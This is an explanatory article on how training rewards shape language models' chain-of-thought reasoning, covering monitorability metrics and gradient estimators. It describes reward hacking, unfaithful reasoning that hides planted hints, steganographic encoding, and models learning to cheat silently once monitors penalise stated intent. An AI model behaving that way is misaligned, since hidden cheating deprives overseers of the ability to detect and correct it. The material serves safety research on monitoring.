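# What happens to a model's internal reasoning when rewards reach it directly

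## What counts as internal reasoning, and how its quality is judged

Large language models produce text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. On hard problems, most current models work through intermediate steps before they answer, and developers, safety researchers and automated systems read those steps to learn what a model is doing and why. Developers also train these models with rewards, which can change the steps as well as the answers. The reasoning may become shorter or more accurate, but it may also no longer show how the model arrived at its answer.

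### Where a model keeps its intermediate work

Chain of thought is the text a model writes while working on a problem, before it answers or acts. Given 17 × 24, a model might write "17 × 20 is 340, 17 × 4 is 68, together 408" and then answer 408. Models need this text because they choose each token in a single forward pass, which sends the input once through a fixed stack of layers and so limits how much they can calculate. In *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?*, Hashim (2026) compares the chain of thought to a scratchpad where the model writes down an intermediate result and then reads it back as input for the next step.

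A memory write is a note or summary that a model saves at one step and reads at a later one. A model that has spent hours repairing a program might save "all tests pass except the date parser, probably time zones" and begin its next session from that line. The note is also ordinary text, but it may be all that the later step has of the earlier work, so anything it omits is lost to the model as well as to a human reader.

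Latent reasoning is intermediate computation done in vectors (lists of numbers) or blends of several tokens instead of ordinary words. For example, engineers can build a network that sends its vectors through the same layers several times before it chooses a word. In the multiplication above, the 340 would then exist only as a pattern of numbers, and a reader would see only "408". This design is called "recurrent depth" or a "looped transformer". Kahn (2026), in *Why are AI safety experts alarmed by reports OpenAI's Astra model uses "recurrent depth"?*, reported that OpenAI had used it for part of GPT-6 Astra, a model released that September, and that OpenAI researchers said they had limited its use to keep the reasoning legible. Davies and Bearman (2026), in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, write that OpenAI has not categorically confirmed the design and that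 they know of no leading model confirmed to reason in a fully latent way.

### Rewards, reward hacking and monitors

In reinforcement learning, a developer gives a model a task, collects many attempts, has a grader score each one, and adjusts the model's parameters so that high-scoring attempts become more likely. The grader may be a person, another model or a program that runs tests. An outcome reward depends only on the final answer or action, while a reasoning reward (or penalty) depends on the intermediate reasoning. For example, a developer might deduct points for a long chain of thought, or for offensive language in it.

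Graders have flaws, which models tend to discover during reinforcement learning. Reward hacking means earning reward by exploiting a flaw in the task or its grading instead of doing the task. For example, a model asked to write a sorting function may write one that only returns the expected outputs of the three tests it can see, which earns full marks if the grader runs only those tests.

A monitor is a person or model that reads another model's reasoning or actions to detect misbehaviour of this kind. When it flags something, the operator can block the response, replace it with a safer one or look more closely. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, note that misbehaving models often state their intention explicitly, as in "Let's hack". OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) describes tests in which monitors with access to the chain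 of thought did substantially better, in almost every setting, than monitors that saw only actions and final outputs.

### Faithful, legible, monitorable

Faithfulness is how accurately the stated reasoning reports what produced the answer. Legibility is how easily a reader can follow it. In an illustration from Anthropic, a medical quiz offers red meat, dietary fat, fish and obesity as possible causes of cancer, and the prompt subtly hints at a wrong answer, fish. The model writes a long explanation of why fish raises the risk of cancer, answers "fish" and never mentions the hint. The explanation is legible because anyone can follow it, but unfaithful because it omits the hint that decided the answer. Reasoning can also be faithful but illegible, for example if a model records its use of the hint in a shorthand that nobody else can decode.

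Either failure defeats a monitor that is looking for leaked answers. Monitorability covers both failures and is how well a monitor can tell what a model is doing, here from its reasoning. *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations* (Guan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) points out that monitorability does not require complete faithfulness. For example, a model doing long multiplication may not write out the step 2 × 2 = 4. The text then omits part of the computation, but this does not hinder a monitor that can fill in the step itself.

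OpenAI's researchers therefore aim for monitorability and care about faithfulness only as far as it affects monitoring. This choice is also practical because, as Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues (2025) observe in *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, nobody can yet read a network's internal computation as a process of reasoning, so there is no true account to compare the text with. The drawback is that a monitorability result holds only for one monitor and one kind of behaviour. OpenAI found its models fairly monitorable overall, but very poorly monitorable on a test of sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear.

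### Planted hints

Researchers can still test faithfulness indirectly by influencing a model's answer and checking whether its chain of thought mentions the influence. They ask the model the same multiple-choice question twice, once without a hint and once with a hint that points to a particular option. If the model switches to the hinted option, the hint probably caused the change. A judge, usually another model, then checks whether the chain of thought acknowledges the hint.

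In Anthropic's 2025 experiment, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hints it had used 25% of the time and DeepSeek's R1 39% of the time. For more troubling hints, such as a message that the model had gained unauthorised access to the answer, the rates were 41% for Claude and 19% for R1. The unfaithful chains of thought, which left out the hint, were on average substantially longer than the faithful ones, so brevity does not explain the omissions.

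Later results vary widely. *Lie to Me* (2026), a test of models with downloadable weights, found a spread of 50 percentage points between models, and acknowledgement rates of nearly 80% for hints that involved breaking rules. Any such figure depends partly on the judge. In *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (2025), rewording the judge's instructions changed the absolute rates, but by similar amounts for all models. Comparisons that use the same judge, either between two models or between one model before and after training, are therefore more reliable than a percentage on its own.

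Tests that use hints also detect only one kind of unfaithfulness, in which a model settles on an answer and then writes a justification for it. Davies and Bearman describe two more. In the first, the written tokens may give the network room to compute while their wording reflects little of that computation. Researchers test for this by altering or deleting parts of the text and checking whether the answer gets worse. In the second, called steganography, the text may carry a hidden code in its choice or order of words. Researchers test for this by rewording the text without changing its apparent meaning. If the model then performs worse, it was relying on the exact words in a way that no reader could see.

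### The monitorability score

To score a monitor, researchers need cases where they know the correct answer. OpenAI built three kinds of test. In an intervention test, researchers change something in the prompt, such as adding a hint, and check whether the monitor detects the effect of that change. In a process test, experts list the few possible routes to a solution, and the monitor identifies which steps the model took. In an outcome-property test, the monitor predicts a measurable feature of the output, such as whether the code contains a cheat.

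The usual summary is g-mean², which Xiong, Chen and Lakkaraju (2026), in *Monitorability as a Free Gift*, state as a simple product:

$$\text{g-mean}^2 = \text{sensitivity} \times \text{specificity}$$

Sensitivity is the share of real cases that the monitor flags, and specificity is the share of innocent cases that it does not flag. The score is the product of the two, so a monitor that flags everything scores zero despite its perfect sensitivity, because its specificity is zero. A monitor that flags half of all cases at random scores 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, which is the baseline for guessing.

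Intervention tests need an adjustment, because some models would have chosen the hinted option anyway. Let $p_1$ be the rate at which the model gives the hinted answer with the hint present, and $p_0$ the rate without it. The smallest share of hinted answers that the hint must account for is

$$R = \frac{p_1 - p_0}{p_1}, \qquad \text{sensitivity} = \min\left(1, \frac{a}{R}\right),$$

where $a$ is the share of those answers for which the monitor finds the hint's influence in the reasoning. Suppose a model picks option C in 20% of plain runs and 80% of hinted runs. Then $R$ is 0.6/0.8, or 0.75. If the monitor detects the hint in 30% of the hinted runs that end in C, sensitivity is 0.30/0.75 = 0.4, and with a specificity of 0.9 the score is 0.36.

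Specificity is more contested than sensitivity. The intervention score uses the geometric mean of two specificities so that false alarms count both with and without the hint, as *Learning to Be Monitored* (2026) explains. Bürger, Komorowski and colleagues omit specificity in *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (2026). They argue that the hint may still have influenced a run that ends on some other answer, so the run can't safely be labeled uninfluenced. *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models* (2026) also reports only sensitivity but calls it the "monitorability score", so numbers with that label are not always comparable.

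Chance can also distort the score. Guan and colleagues sample each question 30 times with the intervention and 30 times without. If a hint has no real effect, about half of the estimated effects will still be positive, and the monitor's score will drop for missing an influence that never existed. To prevent this, they use 60% of the samples to decide whether the effect is real and the other 40% to compute the score. They report no intervention result if fewer than 10% of questions pass this test.

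### Readability ratings

Legibility is easier to rate, since a reader needs only the text. Emmons and colleagues use a scale from 0 (gibberish, or a different language from the user's) to 4 (easy to follow throughout). A second scale measures coverage, which is whether the text contains every step a person would need to reach the same answer. A language model does the rating. The researchers first checked it against examples they had damaged by hand. They then tested it on text they had encoded, translated into an invented language or filled with nonsense words, and its legibility ratings fell to half the maximum or less. The five models they examined in 2025 all scored above 97% of the maximum for legibility and above 95% for coverage.

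Those ratings cover only hard problems that the model solved, and they can be high even when the reasoning omits a cause of the answer. If the hint in the medical quiz had pointed to the right answer, a clear and complete medical argument could have earned 4 on both scales without mentioning the hint. The reasoning of more recent models is also harder to read. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the UK AI Security Institute found Astra's reasoning more compressed than that of its predecessors. The institute's testers could generally understand the text but found more phrases whose meaning was unclear.

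### Reasoning a task requires, and reasoning a model volunteers

Korbak and colleagues give two reasons why a chain of thought might reveal what a model is doing. The first is necessity, because some tasks are too long for the model to complete without writing. Within a forward pass of a standard transformer, the network design behind nearly all leading models, information moves only from earlier layers to later ones. To start a new calculation from a late result, the model has to write a token and read it back, so a long enough series of steps must pass through the text. The second reason is propensity, meaning that models tend to reason in writing even when they don't need to.

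Training pressure may affect reasoning that a model volunteers differently from reasoning that it needs. A model can drop an optional remark without doing worse on the task. If it can't reach the answer without the written steps, then to remove them training would have to produce a rewording, a code or a way of doing the work inside the forward pass. Tests with planted hints mostly measure the propensity to volunteer reasoning, because copying a hinted letter takes no working out. Anthropic acknowledges that its questions were not hard enough to require a chain of thought, and that models might be less able to avoid mentioning their real reasons on harder tasks.

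Even when a model needs written reasoning to reach an answer, the text can omit factors that influenced that answer. Bürger and colleagues selected medical diagnoses that a model had less than a 1% chance of giving without a chain of thought. The patient's sex influenced at least 19% of the correct diagnoses and a clinical attribute influenced at least 24%, but the text almost never mentioned either influence. A model may need written reasoning to work through laboratory values but still take account of the patient's sex in a single unwritten step. The text's usefulness to a monitor therefore depends on whether the misbehaviour itself requires written reasoning. The researchers expect reasoning to become monitorable where the model must spend many consecutive steps on what the monitor is looking for, but they have not tested that case.

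The boundary also moves as models improve. The UK institute estimated the length, in minutes, of competition mathematics problems that a model can solve half the time with no written reasoning. The estimate was 30.9 minutes for Astra and 3.6 for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, although OpenAI reports the institute's warning that problems seen in training may have inflated the result. Controllability, a model's ability to follow instructions about what its chain of thought may contain, also rose. Astra complied in 93% of samples and GPT-5.6 Sol in 48%, but compliance was much lower over long stretches of reasoning. A model with high controllability can leave out reasoning it would otherwise write down, though it may not do so unprompted.

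### How reward reaches the reasoning

Reward can reach intermediate steps by three routes. The most direct is a grader that reads them. If the grader deducts points whenever the chain of thought mentions cheating, a model can avoid the penalty by no longer cheating or by no longer mentioning it. The second outcome is obfuscation, in which the behaviour continues but the reasoning no longer reveals it. Obfuscation need not be deliberate, since training reinforces whatever scores well.

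Even when the reward depends only on the answer, the training update makes the whole successful attempt more likely, including every token of its chain of thought. The same parameters usually produce both the reasoning and the answer, so penalizing what a model writes in its answers may also change how it reasons. A change in reasoning caused by a reward based only on the output is called spillover.

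With latent reasoning, a reward can also reach the intermediate steps through the gradient, which is the calculation of how small changes in a network's numbers would change its score. The gradient cannot pass directly through the choice of a word, because that choice is all-or-nothing. But the vectors used in latent reasoning vary smoothly, so a developer can trace how each number affects the final result and adjust the intermediate steps themselves, without a grader reading them.

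## How a reward changes reasoning: the gradient estimators

Reinforcement learning moves a model's parameters in the direction that raises its expected reward. Developers can't compute that direction exactly for a language model, because they would have to sum over every text the model could write, so they estimate it from a handful of sampled attempts. The estimator they choose determines which intermediate steps a reward changes.

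### From the objective to the gradient

Let $x$ be the prompt, $z$ the chain of thought and $y$ the answer. A model with parameters $\theta$ samples its reasoning with probability $\pi_\theta(z\mid x)$ and then its answer with probability $\pi_\theta(y\mid x,z)$. If a grader gives an outcome reward $R_{\text{out}}(y)$ and a reasoning reward $R_{\text{reason}}(z)$, training tries to maximize

$$J(\theta)=\mathbb{E}\big[R_{\text{out}}(y)+R_{\text{reason}}(z)\big]=\sum_{z,y}\pi_\theta(z,y\mid x)\,\big[R_{\text{out}}(y)+R_{\text{reason}}(z)\big].$$

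A developer who grades only answers sets $R_{\text{reason}}$ to zero.

The grader's scores do not depend on $\theta$, so the derivative falls on the probabilities alone. Writing $R$ for the sum of the two rewards,

$$\nabla_\theta J=\sum_{z,y}R\;\nabla_\theta\,\pi_\theta(z,y\mid x).$$

This is not yet an average over attempts, so sampling can't estimate it. The chain rule for logarithms fixes that. Since $\nabla\log\pi=\nabla\pi/\pi$, each $\nabla\pi$ can be replaced by $\pi\,\nabla\log\pi$, and the factor $\pi$ turns the sum back into an expectation:

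$$\nabla_\theta J=\mathbb{E}\big[R\;\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(z,y\mid x)\big].$$

In practice, we estimate the gradient of the expected reward by sampling several attempts, assigning each a reward, multiplying that reward by the gradient of the attempt's log-probability, and averaging the results. Statisticians call $\nabla\log\pi$ the score function, so this is called the score-function estimator, though it is better known in machine learning as REINFORCE. *Gradient Estimation Using Stochastic Computation Graphs* (Schulman, Heess and colleagues, 2015) points out that the estimator uses only the reward's value, not its gradient. The reward can therefore come from a person's rating or from a test suite that either passes or fails.

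### Which reward reaches which tokens

The log-probability of an attempt is the log-probability of its reasoning plus that of its answer. Multiplying out gives

$$\nabla_\theta J=\underbrace{\mathbb{E}\big[(R_{\text{out}}+R_{\text{reason}})\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(z\mid x)\big]}_{\text{reasoning tokens}}+\underbrace{\mathbb{E}\big[R_{\text{out}}\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x,z)\big]}_{\text{answer tokens}}+\underbrace{\mathbb{E}\big[R_{\text{reason}}\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x,z)\big]}_{=\,0}.$$

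An outcome reward changes reasoning that the grader never reads because $R_{\text{out}}$ multiplies the reasoning-token term. If a model writes "I'll just return the three expected outputs" and its program passes the tests, the update makes that admission more likely. The same reward would also reinforce reasoning that didn't mention the cheating.

The last term vanishes because $R_{\text{reason}}$ depends only on $z$. Once the reasoning is fixed, the reward is a constant and comes outside the average over answers, which leaves

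$$\sum_y\pi_\theta(y\mid x,z)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x,z)=\nabla_\theta\sum_y\pi_\theta(y\mid x,z)=\nabla_\theta 1=0.$$

The answer comes after the reasoning, so it can't affect the grader's score for the reasoning. The product of that score and the gradient of an answer token's log-probability therefore averages to zero, but it is not zero in any single sample. A program that multiplies every token's gradient by the total reward includes this product, so it adds noise to the answer-token gradient without adding signal. Schulman and colleagues prove the general rule that each sampled variable needs credit only for the rewards downstream of it.

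The log-probability of the chain of thought $z$ is a sum over its tokens, and the estimator multiplies the whole sum by one number, so every token gets the same weight. If a successful attempt contains a wrong turn, a correction and an irrelevant remark, the estimator reinforces all of it. Only averaging over many attempts separates the steps that helped from those that didn't, and this takes longer when there are more tokens.

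### Baselines and groups of attempts

The plain estimator is very noisy. If a grader gives every attempt either 10 or 11 points, each sampled attempt gets a strong push upward and the useful one-point difference is hard to detect. By the same calculation that removed the last term above, any constant $b$ multiplied by $\nabla\log\pi$ averages to zero, so a developer can reduce the noise by subtracting a constant from the reward without changing the expected gradient. The constant is called a baseline, and the reward minus the baseline is called the advantage. The average reward is an obvious choice for $b$.

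Language-model developers usually obtain a baseline by sampling a group of $K$ attempts at the same prompt. In REINFORCE Leave-One-Out (RLOO), the baseline for each attempt is the mean reward of the others. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) subtracts the mean of the whole group and divides by its standard deviation:

$$A_k^{\text{RLOO}}=r_k-\frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{j\neq k}r_j,\qquad A_k^{\text{GRPO}}=\frac{r_k-\text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}.$$

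If a model makes four attempts at 17 × 24 and only one reaches 408, that attempt gets a reward of 1 and the others get 0. RLOO gives the correct attempt an advantage of 1 and each wrong one −1/3, while GRPO gives them 1.73 and −0.58. The negative advantages make every token of a failed attempt less likely, including any sound reasoning steps in it.

Kwiatkowski, Butt and colleagues (2026), in *Likelihood-Based Reward Designs for General LLM Reasoning*, describe RLOO as an unbiased version of GRPO. GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, which can magnify a small reasoning reward. Suppose all four attempts pass the tests, but the grader deducts 0.1 from one of them because its chain of thought mentions cheating. The rewards are 1, 1, 1 and 0.9. Under RLOO, the penalized attempt has an advantage of −0.1. Under GRPO, it has an advantage of −1.73, the same as if the grader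 had deducted a full point. Whenever the outcome rewards in a group are all equal, the reasoning reward alone determines the ranking, and GRPO scales the advantages to the same size however small the developer made that reward.

### One set of weights

So far the gradient has been divided by tokens, but the same parameters normally produce all of them. After a small step of size $\eta$ in a direction $g$, the log-probability of some piece of reasoning $z'$ changes by about

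$$\Delta\log\pi_\theta(z'\mid x)\approx\eta\;g\cdot\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(z'\mid x).$$

Let $g$ be the answer-token part of the gradient. If separate networks wrote the reasoning and the answer, the inner product of $g$ with the gradient of the reasoning's log-probability would be zero, because the two gradients would involve different parameters. When the same weights produce both, the product is rarely zero. For example, a penalty on the word "hack" in answers changes parameters that also set the word's probability in the chain of thought, which is one way spillover can arise.

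Separate networks would remove only the coupling through the weights, since $R_{\text{out}}$ would still reach the reasoning network through the reasoning-token term. *Language Models Are Hidden Reasoners* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2024) begins its derivation with a separate "reasoner" and then uses the answering model for that role too, to simplify learning.

### Differentiating through the steps themselves

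Latent reasoning lets the gradient pass through an intermediate vector, and an estimate obtained in this way is called a pathwise estimator.

When the vector is random, the developer first has to move the randomness out of the way, a trick called reparameterization. Instead of drawing $v$ from a bell curve with mean $\mu$ and spread $\sigma$, draw noise $\varepsilon$ from a fixed bell curve and set $v=\mu+\sigma\varepsilon$. The noise no longer depends on the parameters, so the derivative can pass inside the average:

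$$\nabla_\theta\,\mathbb{E}[f(v)]=\mathbb{E}\big[f'(v)\,\nabla_\theta v\big].$$

With $f(v)=v^2$ and $\mu=\sigma=1$, the true gradient in $\mu$ is 2. Both estimates average 2, but the pathwise estimate, $2v$, has a standard deviation of 2, while the score-function estimate has a standard deviation of about 5.5. Schulman and colleagues write that the score-function estimator's variance often grows in proportion to the number of sampled dimensions, which usually favours the pathwise method for large vectors. They add an exception for very rough functions, where tiny changes have huge effects and pathwise gradients become unstable.

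Many forms of latent reasoning involve no noise at all. The network computes a vector $h_\theta(x)$ and then samples an ordinary written answer. The reward may still be a pass or a fail, which has no slope, so developers combine the two methods. The score function handles the sampled answer and the chain rule handles everything before it:

$$\nabla_\theta J=\mathbb{E}\Big[R_{\text{out}}(y)\;\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta\big(y\mid x,h_\theta(x)\big)\Big].$$

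Here the gradient passes through $h_\theta$ as well as through the layers that produce the answer. The survey *Monte Carlo Gradient Estimation in Machine Learning* (2019) notes that the two kinds of estimator are easy to combine. Each number in the vector gets its own derivative, which depends on how that number affected the answer's probability, whereas all the tokens in a written chain of thought get the same advantage.

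### Gradients for choices between words

Researchers would like equally detailed credit for words. Wu (2022) explains in *Learning with Latent Structures in Natural Language Processing* that the obstacle is the operation that picks the highest-scoring option. Its gradient is zero almost everywhere, because a slight change in the scores usually doesn't change which option is picked, and it is undefined at the points where the choice switches.

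Gumbel-Softmax gets around this by softening the choice. A program can sample a word by adding a type of random noise called Gumbel noise to each word's log-probability and picking the word with the largest total. Gumbel-Softmax keeps the noise but assigns weights to the words instead of picking one, such as 0.7 for "cat" and 0.3 for "dog", and later layers receive the corresponding blend. A temperature controls how soft the blend is, and near zero almost all the weight falls on one word. According to *REBAR* (Tucker, Mnih and colleagues, 2017), the gradient is exact for the softened model but biased for the real one, and lowering the temperature reduces the bias but increases the variance without limit.

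The straight-through estimator keeps the hard choice when the model runs, but computes the gradient as if the chosen word were equal to its scores, so the derivative passes "straight through" the selection step. The gradient estimate is also biased, but Wu reports that the method works well in practice and that researchers are still trying to establish why.

### A worked example

Tucker and colleagues show the harm that bias can do with a problem small enough to solve by hand. They minimize the quantity below, but treating it as a reward to maximize makes the comparison with training easier. Let $z$ be a single yes-or-no choice, equal to 1 with probability $p$ and 0 otherwise, and let the reward be $(z-0.45)^2$. Choosing 1 earns 0.3025 and choosing 0 earns 0.2025, so

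$$J(p)=0.3025\,p+0.2025\,(1-p)=0.2025+0.1\,p.$$

The gradient in $p$ is +0.1 everywhere, and training should raise $p$ all the way to 1. Start at $p=0.2$.

The score-function estimate is the reward times $1/p$ when $z=1$, and the reward times $-1/(1-p)$ when $z=0$. It equals 1.51 a fifth of the time and −0.25 otherwise, with an average of 0.1 and a standard deviation of about 0.7. Four samples in five have the wrong sign, but the rare large positive ones outweigh them. Subtracting the average reward of 0.2225 as a baseline changes the two values to 0.4 and 0.025. Both are now positive, and the estimate still averages 0.1, but its standard deviation falls to 0.15. Reducing the standard error to half the gradient takes about 200 samples without the baseline and 9 with it.

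The straight-through estimate uses the slope of the reward, $2(z-0.45)$. This is 1.1 when $z=1$ and −0.9 when $z=0$, so the average is

$$0.2\times1.1+0.8\times(-0.9)=-0.5.$$

The sign is wrong, and using more samples makes the estimate more likely to have that wrong sign. The slope at $z=0$ is correct locally, since moving from 0 to 0.1 would lower the reward. But $z$ can only jump to 1, on the other side of the dip, where the reward is higher. If $p$ started below 0.45, straight-through training would on average drive it to 0, the worse option.

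Gumbel-Softmax also gives credit for in-between values that the real model never uses, so it has the same problem, to a degree that depends on the temperature.

| Estimator at $p=0.2$ | Average | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| True gradient | +0.10 | none |
| Score function | +0.10 | 0.71 |
| Score function with the average reward as baseline | +0.10 | 0.15 |
| Straight-through | −0.50 | 0.80 |
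| Gumbel-Softmax, temperature 1 | −0.14 | 0.36 |
| Gumbel-Softmax, temperature 0.1 | +0.04 | about 1.5 |

At temperature 1, the estimate is fairly steady but has the wrong sign. At 0.1, the sign is right, but the average estimate is less than half the true value and the noise is four times as large. In Tucker and colleagues' own runs, every unbiased method found the right solution, while the softened one converged to a random mixture of 0 and 1. They note that lowering the temperature fixed this simple case. Their method, REBAR, uses the softened gradient only to cancel noise in the score-function estimate, and corrects for the bias this would introduce.

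Unbiased methods can give estimates that are very noisy relative to the true gradient when the options are nearly equal. *Backpropagation through the Void* (2017) makes the options nearly equal by moving the target from 0.45 to 0.499. The true gradient falls fifty-fold, to 0.002, but at $p=0.2$ the standard deviation of the plain score-function estimate only falls to about 0.63. Similarly, when a choice of wording barely affects the reward, the expected gradient is tiny, and for a long time sampling noise can shift that choice more than the reward does.

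This example is also the worst case for a method that relies on slopes, because its reward dips between the two permitted values. If the reward were $3z$ instead of $(z-0.45)^2$, the straight-through estimate would always be right. In a real network, the size of the bias depends on how the network responds to blends of words, which the experiments on soft tokens address.

### Rewarding reasoning for making the right answer likely

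Between grading the answer and grading the text lies a reward that does neither in the usual sense. If the developer knows the correct answer $a^*$, a program can place it after the model's reasoning and read off how probable the model finds it:

$$R(z)=\log\pi_\theta(a^*\mid x,z).$$

Suppose the model gives "408" a probability of 0.9 after one chain of thought for 17 × 24 and 0.3 after another. The rewards are the log-probabilities, −0.11 and −1.20. With only these two chains in the group, RLOO gives them advantages of +1.10 and −1.10. The model doesn't have to generate an answer to compute these rewards.

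This is formally a reasoning reward, because it is a function of $z$, but in substance it is close to an outcome reward. No grader judges whether the wording is clear or honest. Kwiatkowski and colleagues point out that without the logarithm, the probability of $a^*$ equals the average of a right-or-wrong grade over all the answers the model might give after that reasoning. Using the probability directly removes the randomness of sampling one answer.

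The reward now depends on the model's own parameters, so its gradient has an extra part:

$$\nabla_\theta J=\mathbb{E}_z\Big[\log\pi_\theta(a^*\mid x,z)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(z\mid x)+\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a^*\mid x,z)\Big].$$

The first part is the score-function term, which makes helpful reasoning more likely. The second is ordinary supervised training on the correct answer, given the reasoning, which teaches the model to use what it has written. Neither part requires the reasoning to be usable by another reader.

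In *Quiet-STaR*, Zelikman, Harik and colleagues (2024) applied the idea to ordinary web text. Their model generated several short "thoughts" after each token of a document. They rewarded each thought according to how much better the model predicted the true next tokens with it than with the average thought at that position. They dropped the negative rewards because training was more stable without them, but acknowledged that this may bias the gradient. The accuracy of Mistral 7B, a small open model, rose from 5.9% to 10.9% on grade-school math problems (GSM8K) and from 36.3% to 47.2% on common-sense questions, without any training on those tasks.

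Chen and colleagues used questions with known answers instead. Their method, LaTRO, samples 16 chains of thought per question and applies RLOO to the log-probability of the answer. On GSM8K it raised accuracy by an average of 12.5 percentage points across three models. The largest gain was for a version of Mistral 7B, which rose from 47.8% to 67.3%. On a set of science questions that the models already answered well, the average gain was about 1 point.

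By 2026 researchers had extended this kind of reward to long answers that no program can check, and the exact formula mattered a great deal. In *Native Reasoning Models*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained models on 200,000 question-answer pairs that contained no reasoning, with answers averaging over 400 tokens. Most tokens in answers that long are easy to predict, which is a problem for a reward based on the average probability per token.

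Suppose a model assigns a probability of 0.99 to each of nine routine tokens in a ten-token answer, and 0.1 to the tenth, which carries the result. The average is 0.901. If the model reasons first, the key token rises to 0.6, but the extra text lowers the routine ones to 0.93. The average falls to 0.897, so the reward is higher without reasoning. A geometric mean (the tenth root of the product) is instead higher with reasoning, at 0.89 compared with 0.79, because a single very improbable token lowers it sharply.

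During training with the average-probability reward, the reasoning quickly became short and repetitive, and a language-model judge rated its quality low. Wang and colleagues' preferred reward gives more weight to tokens that are hard for the model to predict without reasoning. With this reward, the chains of thought stayed long and the judge's ratings held up or improved. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model trained with it averaged 56.2 over nine benchmarks, compared with 50.8 with the average-probability reward and 46.0 with supervised training alone. On GSM8K, it scored 76.0, compared with 29.0 with supervised training.

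Kwiatkowski and colleagues also saw a collapse with the log-probability reward when they trained two 3-billion-parameter models. The chain of thought shrank and then recovered on mathematics problems with short answers, but it never recovered on long proofs. One model's reasoning fell from 474 tokens to about 9, including formatting, and its predictions became no better than those of a model trained without reasoning. Penalties that kept the text long made performance worse. The researchers attribute the initial drop to a correlation in the untrained model between shorter reasoning and more probable answers, but they can't fully explain why the reasoning stays short. One of their hypotheses is that when an answer is long, the network can do the reasoning internally while writing it.

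The two results do not clearly contradict each other, since the studies differ in models, data and reward. Wang and colleagues also credited reasoning only when it beat an empty chain of thought, and added a separate loss that taught the model to mark where reasoning begins and ends. Together, the results suggest that a reward for usefulness preserves written reasoning only where it improves the particular measure of usefulness in the reward formula. *Fast Quiet-STaR* (2025) deliberately removed written thoughts. Its training reduces the number of thought tokens in stages and ends with reinforcement learning that returns the model to predicting text without any.

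Other designs assign credit more precisely within a chain of thought. *GeneralThinker* (2026) uses the log-probability of the correct answer to distinguish between attempts that a pass-or-fail check would score the same. *Stepwise Penalization for Length-Efficient Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) divides the text into steps and measures how much each one raises that log-probability. Steps that add nothing earn no reward, and the method divides the length penalty among steps according to their contribution. This should remove padding, but it could also remove a remark such as "this test looks broken, I should tell the user", which may be the most useful line for a monitor but doesn't make the expected answer more probable.

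### Why credit leaves readability open

An estimator settles which computations receive credit for a reward, how finely, and with how much error. Whether those computations stay readable is a separate matter, and a short argument shows why an outcome reward can't decide it. Take any model and any reversible code $c$ that replaces one text with another. Imagine a second model that writes $c(z)$ wherever the first writes $z$, and that understands the code equally well:

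$$\pi'(c(z)\mid x)=\pi(z\mid x),\qquad \pi'(y\mid x,c(z))=\pi(y\mid x,z).$$

The second model gives every answer with the same probability as the first, so its expected $R_{\text{out}}$ is identical, even if one model's chain of thought is plain English and the other's is unreadable. A reward based on the probability of the correct answer also scores the two models equally.

Reasoning stays in English, then, mostly because of where training starts. A model that has learned from human text samples human-like reasoning, and the score-function estimator can reinforce only what the model samples. To switch to a code, the model would have to pass through many half-learned versions that do worse. Some developers also penalize the model for drifting from the original. LaTRO subtracts $\beta\log(\pi_\theta/\pi_0)$ from the reward for each chain of thought, where $\pi_0$ is the model before training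 and $\beta$ was 0.05 for mathematics. A token that the trained model writes with probability 0.5, but that the original would have written once in a million times, lowers the reward by about 0.66. Wang and colleagues set this penalty to zero. Even where the penalty applies, it favors familiar wording whether or not that wording is truthful. A fluent chain of thought that omits the real reason for an answer may be just as probable under the original model as one that states it.

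Reasoning text can also be readable without containing the computation behind the answer. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that models can learn to produce steps that look mathematically serious but don't do the necessary work, if such steps earn reward. In a simpler case, it says, reasoning may grow wordier merely because longer answers tended to score higher.

A reward on reasoning can give different scores to readable and unreadable text, or to open and silent misbehaviour, where an outcome reward scores them equally, but the behaviour it favours may not be the one the developer intended. Suppose cheating always passes the tests and honest work passes 60% of the time. With an outcome reward alone, open and silent cheating both earn 1. If the developer deducts 0.5 whenever the chain of thought mentions cheating, open cheating earns 0.5, honest work averages 0.6 and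 silent cheating still earns 1. Honest work now scores higher than open cheating, as the developer hoped, but silent cheating scores highest. If the model never cheats silently in the sampled attempts, the estimator can't reinforce silent cheating, and honest work gains. Once a few silent cheats appear, they receive the largest advantages in their groups.

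## Three views on rewarding reasoning, and where they part

Researchers broadly agree that rewards can make a chain of thought less informative, but they disagree about what developers should do. Some want developers to apply no rewards to the reasoning. Others think this leaves much of the danger in place, because rewards on answers, text from earlier models and new model designs also change how a model reasons. Still others would reward the reasoning in ways chosen to keep it informative. Several researchers have argued for more than one of these positions.

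### Keep rewards away from the reasoning

OpenAI's *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025) advises developers not to apply strong optimization pressure directly to the chains of thought of their most advanced models. When OpenAI penalized a coding model for thoughts about cheating, the model learned to cheat without revealing its intent.

This advice rests on a difference between reasoning and answers. Developers train answers to look helpful and harmless, so a model rarely states a bad plan in one. If the reward depends only on the outcome, however, the chain of thought only has to help the model reach a good answer, however it looks. As Korbak and colleagues point out, it can therefore contain things that developers penalize in answers, such as an intention to misbehave. OpenAI compares it to a person's private thoughts, which nobody punishes. Once a grader penalizes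 the reasoning, it has to look good too.

Training a model against a monitor can make the monitor less reliable even if the model cheats less. Suppose a model cheats in 20 of 100 attempts and a monitor catches 16 of them. The developer discards those 16, so 4 of the remaining 84 attempts are cheats, or about 5%. The developer then trains the model against the monitor. Cheating falls to 12 attempts in 100, but the model now hides it and the monitor catches only one. Of the 99 attempts that pass, 11 are cheats, or about 11%, which is more than twice the earlier rate.

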